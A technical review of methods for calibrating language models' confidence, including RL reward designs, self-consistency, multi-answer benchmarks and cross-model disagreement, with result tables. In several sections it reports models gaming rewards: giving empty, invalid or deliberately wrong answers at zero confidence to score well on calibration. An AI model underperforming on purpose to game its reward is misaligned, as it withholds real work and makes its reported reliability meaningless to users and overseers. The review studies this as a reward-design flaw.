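In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues used the logarithmic reward. Their model first answers a question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and changes only how the model states its confidence, so the model cannot increase its reward by changing its answer.

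The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and compared their method with several others. The trained probe in the table is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Self-consistency | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
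| Logarithmic reward | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

After training, the model's calibration was almost perfect, and it needed only a single reply to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than self-consistency did. The model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above before training, but used most of the scale afterwards.

The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, although not always as well. AUROC rose to between 0.86 and 0.91 in all four. ECE fell to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 0.130 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Using labelled questions to rescale the confidence scores might remove much of that error.

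The benefits carried over only partly to new subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on trivia lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised its AUROC from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. Li and colleagues, who ran the same method as a comparison for CogAlign, found a much lower AUROC of 0.621 for Llama-3-8B, averaged over TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. The strong result on TriviaQA may therefore depend on details of the training.

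Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used QAMPARI to train a model to state a separate confidence for each answer it lists. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to about 0.1.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Fixing the answers protects accuracy, but it also prevents the model from learning to answer better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains both at once with a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). It adds 1 to the Brier reward when the answer is right:

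- right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c²

The added 1 is essential. When the researchers trained a model's whole reply with the Brier reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 0%. The model wrote empty or trivial answers and stated a confidence of 0, so its ECE was perfect.

With the added 1, an answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p² if the model states p as its confidence. The average is 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

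The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. Before stating its confidence, the model writes out its reasoning, its answer and an analysis of what could be wrong. One version was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and another on 15,000 maths problems. The first two results columns show results for the HotpotQA version, and the last shows results for the maths version on three sets of maths problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, then AUROC.

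| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 | 56.1% / 0.39 / 0.56 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 | 72.9% / 0.10 / 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 |

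RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy gained by rewarding right answers alone, and its confidence was far better calibrated. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, was as well calibrated as RLCR on maths and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78 on maths only after a short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty. That training lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, partly because the model had learned to put a number in the answer field.

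The average ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets combines errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, since confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the model was mostly underconfident. On SimpleQA, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of that, since confidence cannot fall below 0%, so the model was mostly overconfident. The model had learned to express doubt, but it did not adjust its confidence enough when a new set of questions was much easier or harder.

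Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than the reward did. Adding the analysis to a model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

The gain was also smaller for a newer model. For Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the reward for right answers only, and accuracy was about 62% in both cases.

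### Scoring several answers

RLCR rewards one answer at a time, but the researchers also tested whether the resulting confidences were consistent across different answers to the same question. They sampled several replies per question, averaged the confidence over the replies that gave the same answer, and added up these averages.

Suppose three of five replies give answer A at 20% confidence and the other two give answer B at 80%. The average confidence is 20% for A and 80% for B, which adds up to a consistent total of 100%. The number of replies giving each answer does not affect the total.

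On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On new datasets they often exceeded 100%, although less than those of the model trained only for right answers. Training each confidence score against whether the answer was correct therefore removes some of the inconsistency that DINCO corrects by division, even though the reward never compares two answers. A model that is still inconsistent on unfamiliar questions might benefit from both RLCR and DINCO.

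The same confidences can help choose an answer. In the example, A wins a simple vote by three to two, but B wins by 1.6 to 0.6 when each vote is weighted by its confidence. On average over seven datasets, this weighted vote was more accurate than both a simple vote and taking the single most confident reply.

### When a deliberately wrong answer earns more

A stronger penalty for badly stated confidence might seem to promise better calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed in July 2026 that it can instead teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. They multiplied the Brier part of the reward by a strength k:

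- right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −kc²

RLCR uses k = 1. Unlike λ, k multiplies the gap between confidence and outcome, and disagreement plays no part. An honest answer with chance p earns

p − kp(1 − p)

on average. At p = 0.4, this is 0.16 for k = 1 and −0.08 for k = 2. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 in both cases, so with k = 2 it is the better choice.

With k = 2, this is true of every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. For any k above 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/k. If the reward is instead 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, the threshold is about 65%.

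A proper scoring rule avoids this flaw if a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Otherwise, a higher chance of being right can lower the average reward. With the Brier part, a right answer earns 1 − k + 2kc more than a wrong one. This difference falls to 1 − k at zero confidence, so k must not exceed 1. A logarithmic reward violates this condition near zero confidence at any strength, but it can meet the condition if the confidence has a lower limit and the strength is low enough. Tan and colleagues found that a strength of 0.19 was safe for confidences above 1/203.

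They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each reward. The table shows accuracy after training, with the logarithmic reward at full strength. As in the RLCR experiments, some questions in the modified HotpotQA lack information needed to answer them.

| Questions | Right answers only | k = 1 | k = 2 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
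| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA, unmodified | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained with k = 2 gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than the model rewarded only for right answers. This would be expected if a model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the model gave up almost completely.

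The theory does not fully predict where this happens. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right about a third of the time, yet it kept trying under k = 2. It may not have been able to tell these problems from the easier ones in the set, which it got right 75% to 95% of the time. If so, its chance of being right across the whole set was high enough for honest answers to earn more. In the modified HotpotQA, missing information is easier to notice. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

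*Beyond Binary Rewards* had also found mixed results with the logarithmic reward. In an artificial task, the model was given up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, it gave an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. This problem did not occur on HotpotQA, where accuracy with the logarithmic reward was 59.5%. Since a model can get a perfect ECE by giving only invalid answers at zero confidence, calibration results from this kind of training mean little without the accuracy.

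### Choosing the direction of the error

A reward can be highest on average when a model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, and still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues arranged a range of rewards on this basis. One, which they call the Brier-log hybrid, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence.

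The table uses the published formulas to show how much average reward the model loses by stating 80% or 40% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

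The Brier reward equally penalises overstating and understating the chance that an answer is right. The hybrid penalises a 20-point overstatement twice as much as a 20-point understatement. Rewarding only right answers does not train the model to state any particular confidence.

A perfectly trained model would be calibrated under any of the last four rewards, because each is highest at 60%. The differences matter only when training is imperfect, as it is in practice. Errors in the direction that is penalised less are then more likely to remain.

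Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and measured accuracy minus average confidence. The results mostly followed the expected order. Models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to shrink as the reward moved towards the other end of the range. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format. On BigMath, the calibration curves for the Brier reward and the hybrid were both close to the diagonal.

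Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33% with the hybrid reward and 53% with the reward for right answers only. The theory does not explain this gap, since the hybrid never makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. The hybrid may give too little reward for progress on hard problems. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.016 to the average reward under the hybrid, 0.03 under the Brier reward and 0.10 when only right answers count. The plain Brier reward with k = 1 is the safer default because it improved calibration with little loss of accuracy in both sets of experiments.

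### Learning from repeated samples

The rewards so far use the outcome of one answer at a time. Another approach samples many answers to each training question and teaches the model to state a confidence based on them, so that users need only one reply. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered experiment in April 2026. The target confidence depended on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example was the model's most common answer followed by that target. This method needs an answer key because it counts correct samples rather than matching ones.

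The plan called for training only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 of the 2,000 questions, and most of their confidence targets were 95%. The model learned to state high confidence everywhere. On new trivia questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping the project after this result.

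The researcher later fixed the problem by training on all 2,000 questions, including the 893 whose most common answer was wrong. These gave the model the examples of its own errors that it needed to learn when to state low confidence. AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when the researcher shuffled the targets among the questions, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format.

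The repaired model was still not well calibrated. It almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Those gaps imply an ECE of about 0.18. The model probably could only learn two values because its training targets were mostly at the extremes.

Accuracy was 49.7%, about as low as in the failed version, so training on false answers does not seem to have caused the drop in accuracy. The model's answers had changed along with its confidence, so some of the higher AUROC could come from answers that are easier to judge. The evidence is also weaker than for the planned test, because the researcher chose the repair after seeing the failure and ran it once on one model.

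On MMLU, which was not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but this increase is hard to interpret because the trained model wrote its answers in a different format.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate confidence without an answer key. They leave the language model unchanged and fit a separate calibrator to its scores. For each calibration question, they draw a main answer and one further answer from the model, and record only whether the two match. A single match is weak evidence of the model's self-consistency on that question, but the share of matches over many questions estimates its average self-consistency.

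Suppose 100 main answers all have a token probability of about 0.9, and the second answer matches the main one in 70 cases. The calibrator then assigns a confidence of about 70% to new answers with that token probability, with a standard error of about five percentage points. This takes only two replies for each of the 100 questions and one for each new question.

Isotonic regression fits this relationship across the whole scale. Like other forms of rescaling, it can barely improve discrimination when it starts from token probabilities. So a second version first trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state. Zollo and colleagues tested the method on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using maths, science and trivia questions. They report substantially better calibration against the true answers, and better discrimination when they trained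 the classifier.

Without an answer key, the method can only calibrate confidence to self-consistency. Zollo and colleagues show that the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and self-consistency plus the gap between self-consistency and accuracy among answers with that confidence. More calibration questions reduce only the first of these two gaps. If 60 of the 100 main answers in the example are right, a confidence of 70% stays ten points too high however many pairs of replies the researchers collect.

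## When disagreement is a poor sign of error

Every disagreement penalty treats a model's support for another answer as evidence against its main answer. This is correct only if disagreement is more common when the main answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model's main answer is right on 60% of questions, and its samples disagree with 20% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The main answer is then right 30% of the time when the samples disagree with it and 80% of the time when they don't, so disagreement is a good reason to lower confidence here.

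If the samples disagreed with 70% of the right answers too, disagreement would carry no information, because answers would be right 60% of the time with or without it. This would also be true if the samples disagreed with only 20% of the wrong answers. In practice, samples disagree with right answers when a question has several, and agree with wrong answers when the model repeats the same error every time.

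### Questions with several right answers

If a model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol and 18 of 20 sampled answers are acetaminophen, which is correct, self-consistency gives that answer a confidence of 0.9. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* contrasts this with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug, where six answers are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen and two are wrong. Eighteen of the 20 answers are still correct, but acetaminophen now gets a confidence of 0.3. Grouping the answers by meaning does not help, because the two drugs are different answers.

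The same paper introduced the MACE benchmark in February 2026 to measure this effect. MACE has 12,000 questions in six domains: awards, political offices, administrative regions, types of number, rivers and languages. Each domain has 500 questions for each number of right answers: one, two, four and six. The wording hardly changes between these groups. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, and widening the range of years adds right answers.

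The researchers tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families, drawing 20 samples per question for the methods that need them. The table shows average accuracy and confidence for Llama 3.1 70B, grouped by how many right answers each question has.

| Measure | One | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
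| Self-consistency | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Text probability | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Probability of "true" when judging its answer | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Stated percentage | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Highest stated percentage among several guesses | 81.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |

Accuracy rises with the number of right answers a question has, while every measure of confidence falls. On questions with one right answer, self-consistency is 3 points above accuracy and the probability of "true" is 31 points above it. On questions with six, self-consistency is 26 points below accuracy and the probability of "true" is 14 points above it. Replacing the probability of "true" with self-consistency therefore improves average calibration when there are one or two right answers and worsens it when there are four or six.

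An equal average of the two measures would still fall as accuracy rises, from a mean of 65% on questions with one right answer to 56% on those with six. Asking for several guesses has an AUROC of 0.484 over the whole benchmark, slightly worse than chance, so it does not help in judging a particular answer, even though its average confidence and accuracy are both close to 60% on questions with four right answers.

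As the number of right answers rose from one to six, self-consistency fell more for larger models: by 15 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 17 points for GPT-4o, but by only 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers' explanation is that larger models have learned more of the right answers and alternate between them, so a model's confidence can fall because it has learned more.

Text probability falls for a similar reason. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model asked to name one winner may split the probability of the first word between them, even if it can identify both. The probability of "true" falls less because the model evaluates one finished answer instead of choosing between several. Dividing by the total confidence across answers would lower the result again. If a model gave 90% to each of six right answers, the total would be 540% and the main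 answer would drop to 17%, unless the weights for contradiction kept compatible alternatives out of the total.

Ambiguous questions seem to weaken uncertainty measures less than questions with several correct answers do. *MAQA* (2024) compared its own multi-answer questions on world knowledge with AmbigQA, a set of questions that people can read in more than one way. The AUROC of uncertainty measures dropped much more on the multi-answer questions. Most AmbigQA questions still call for a single answer, and a model that settles on one reading need not vary its answers.

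### Adding up the well-supported answers

The remedy proposed alongside MACE is semantic confidence aggregation (SCA), which adds up the support for all the answers the model considers likely. It groups the samples by meaning and gives each group C a weight P(C), the sum of the text probabilities p(s) of its samples:

P(C) = Σ p(s), over the samples s in C

confidence = Σ P(C), over the groups with P(C) > τ

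The threshold τ removes groups that may have appeared by chance. The researchers tuned it on a fifth of the questions and got 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, but setting it to zero worked equally well. Without a threshold, the samples don't need to be grouped, because the score is the sum of the text probabilities of all 20 samples.

SCA without a threshold had an AUROC of 0.805 on questions with one right answer, compared with 0.802 for self-consistency. On the full mixture, the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. SCA was also the best method on the full mixture for most of the other models, but for Qwen2.5-32B the model's own judgement scored higher than SCA (0.770 against 0.738).

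SCA's lead is small, and its AUROC still falls as the mixture broadens. The formula suggests why. If every answer has only one wording and the model writes answer s with probability p(s), the expected score from N samples without a threshold is

N · Σ p(s)²

This is N times the chance that two samples are identical. With the proportions from the headache question (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), 20 samples give an expected score of 9.2. The Tylenol proportions (0.9 and 0.1) give 16.4. SCA therefore still penalises a model for giving several right answers, but more mildly than self-consistency does. It lowers the score by 44%, whereas self-consistency cut the confidence in acetaminophen by two-thirds.

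A text that appears several times adds its probability each time, so these scores are not probabilities. The researchers tested only how well SCA ranks answers. Anyone who wants calibrated confidence would still have to rescale the scores using labelled questions.

The formula doesn't check whether the answers it adds up can all be true, so overconfidence can return. Suppose half the samples say that an actor was born in 1980 and half say 1990. A variant that the researchers also tested adds up the groups' shares of the samples instead of their text probabilities, counting only groups above a tuned threshold of 0.25. It would give this question 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or full confidence, even though at most one year is right. If the samples that said 1990 had each named a different year instead, only 1980 would pass the threshold and the score would be 0.5. A strong wrong rival would therefore double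 the confidence, but under the voting argument it should bring a heavier penalty.

SCA also gives each question a single score, whichever answer the model gives. If the model's main answer is one of the two wrong headache remedies, it receives the same high score as ibuprofen would.

The clearest sign of harm comes from 500 questions in Natural Questions, most of which have one right answer. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.780 on them, compared with 0.756 for SCA without a threshold, a difference small enough to be chance. The risk should be greatest for a model that often alternates between two plausible falsehoods, or between a truth and one popular misconception.

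### Errors the model repeats

When a model repeats the same error across samples, the samples agree and the penalty deducts nothing. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the wrong main answer. They tracked such errors in Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer, so self-consistent errors make up a growing share of all errors.

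Entropy over the samples failed to detect self-consistent errors on trivia and with three other models, as it had with Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Its AUROC for these errors was between 0.36 and 0.54. It can fall below 0.5 because the samples disagree a little on some right answers but not on these errors. The models' own judgements of their answers were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. This supports combining self-consistency with stated confidence instead of relying on the samples alone.

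In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (July 2026) examined how often high agreement misleads on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. High agreement means at least 80% of the samples chose the same option.

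| Model | Mean agreement | Accuracy of the majority | ECE | Questions with high agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than the middle model's. Its ECE of 0.41 equals the difference between its mean agreement and its accuracy, so agreement exceeded accuracy at almost every level of agreement. Almost half of its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

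More sampling would not have exposed many of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, whatever the prompt. Ding notes that a minority of the questions may have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, which would inflate this figure.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Shuffling the options between samples should therefore make the samples disagree on some questions where they would otherwise repeat the same error, without requiring more samples.

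Ding repeated the test on 48 GPQA questions with three Claude models, drawing ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. The test is too small to estimate these rates precisely, but it shows the same weakness in models a year newer than GPT-4.1.

Even when a model makes few errors, disagreement between samples can miss some of them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by a Claude Sonnet model. All three further samples supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Sonnet errors. Averaging the models' own confidence with this support improved some measures and worsened others, and none of the changes was clearly distinguishable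 from chance.

Popular misconceptions are one source of repeated errors. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested several measures on TruthfulQA. Entropy across sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. The researchers' explanation is that when a model has learned a misconception, it states it confidently, so any measure based on its output reflects the misconception rather than the truth. Classifiers trained on the model's internal state did much better (0.80 to 0.94), but they needed labelled answers.

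The researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answers in this test. Entropy calculated from fresh samples would be the same for both answers to a question, so the design alone could keep the AUROC close to 0.5. However, a test on models' own answers gave a similar result.

### Asking other models

That test comes from Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study presented at ICLR 2026. It compares a model's answers with those of other models, which may not share its errors. The method uses two quantities:

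- A = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- T = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of all the models in the group

Similarity comes from comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning. Hamidieh and colleagues call T − A epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether this is the right model to trust. Adding it to A gives total uncertainty, which equals T, so the model's agreement with itself cancels out. If a model repeats one false answer, A is zero. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.4 to the group's answers, T is 0.6 and the error can be detected. If the other models give the same false answer, T is also zero.

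The group consisted of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Hamidieh said in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models trained by different companies was the easiest way to get a suitable group and worked better than more complex approaches. To keep the amount of computation equal, the researchers compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model. Each dataset had 100 prompts. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models, each tested in turn.

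| Task | Own samples only (A) | All five models (T) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Disagreement between models helped on every task. Of the large gains, the one on HotpotQA is the most convincing, because each model made about 30 to 40 errors there. On CoQA and translation, the models were right on 91% to 97% of the prompts, so each AUROC is based on fewer than ten errors.

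Taking more samples from one model is no substitute for sampling several models. In a separate TriviaQA test, 20 samples from a single model gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. AUROC also rose for commercial models on SimpleQA, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamidieh and colleagues also varied the weights, putting λ on A and 1 − λ on T − A. The best λ was 0.3 for CoQA, 0.4 for HotpotQA and 0.6 for TriviaQA. Equal weights gave an AUROC within 0.025 of the best on each dataset, so the choice of λ again had little effect on ranking. They did not measure ECE, and T is not the probability of an error, so their results don't show whether comparing models improves calibration.

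Comparing models does not solve the problem of questions with several right answers. Two models can give different summaries or headache remedies that are both correct, and Hamidieh and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. A strong model can also lose confidence because weaker ones are wrong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, but its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when its confidence score took the other models' answers into account.

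The smallest gain was on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers there. It would also be small if the models had learned the same misconceptions, and several studies suggest that shared errors are common:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 2,485 pairs of models estimated that two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and only two points higher for models from the same company.
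- Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would have produced about five such matches.
- On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model (91%).
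- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one.

Models shared fewer errors in other tests. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 maths problems. Four of the six were genuine errors, which came from shared conventions such as reporting an enthalpy per mole.

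The results conflict less than they seem to, because the 60% and 87% figures cover only questions that all the compared models got wrong, while the 9.6% figure also counts questions that the second model got right. Matching errors are also more likely on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, because there are only a few wrong options. The relevant measure for a penalty is how often other models repeat a given error, counting the questions they answer correctly. By that measure, a second model can expose many of the errors that the first makes repeatedly in trivia and science, but it will miss those that most models have learned from similar training data.

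### Which mixtures of questions suit a penalty

Whether a penalty improves calibration depends on how many questions of each kind a user asks. Take a group of answers with raw confidence c, accuracy a and average disagreement d. Subtracting λd brings the group's confidence closer to its accuracy only if

0 < λd < 2(c − a)

The deduction improves a group's calibration only if the group is overconfident and the deduction is above zero but less than twice the overconfidence. Guesses usually meet this condition because their accuracy is far below the stated confidence. Answers to questions with several right answers often fail it because they are accurate but disagree a lot. Repeated errors never meet it because the answers don't disagree, so the deduction is zero.

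Guesses and right answers with the same level of disagreement end up with the same confidence. A calibration curve can therefore plot both groups as a single point, which shows only their combined accuracy.

In an invented example, a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions, and λ is 1. On 50 questions, it gives the same answer in every sample, so its confidence stays at 90%. On the other 50, d is 0.6, so the penalty lowers its confidence to 30%. Some of these 50 answers are guesses, which are right 30% of the time. The rest answer questions that have several right answers, and are right 90% of the time. The table shows ECE and AUROC before and after the penalty for three mixtures of these two kinds of answer.

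| Mixture | Stable right answers | Repeated errors | Guesses | Several right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many guesses | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 0.24 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.77 |
| Many questions with several right answers | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 0.06 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Many repeated errors | 25 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 0.44 → 0.26 | 0.50 → 0.54 |

When most of the disputed answers are guesses, the answers at 30% confidence are right 42% of the time, so the penalty is slightly too strong but much better than none. When most come from questions with several right answers, the answers at 30% confidence are right 78% of the time, and the model becomes badly underconfident. The penalty does more harm than good when those answers are right more than 60% of the time, which is halfway between the confidence with the penalty (30%) and without it (90%). In this example, that happens when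 guesses make up less than half of the disputed answers. With λ = 0.5, confidence falls only to 60%, and the penalty helps as long as guesses make up more than a quarter of the disputed answers.

Repeated errors limit what the penalty can achieve, though they do not make it harmful. In the third mixture, the 50 stable answers keep a confidence of 90%, but only half are correct. They account for 0.20 of the remaining ECE, and no value of λ can reduce that. Repeated errors also damage discrimination most, because they have the same high confidence as the model's most reliable answers.
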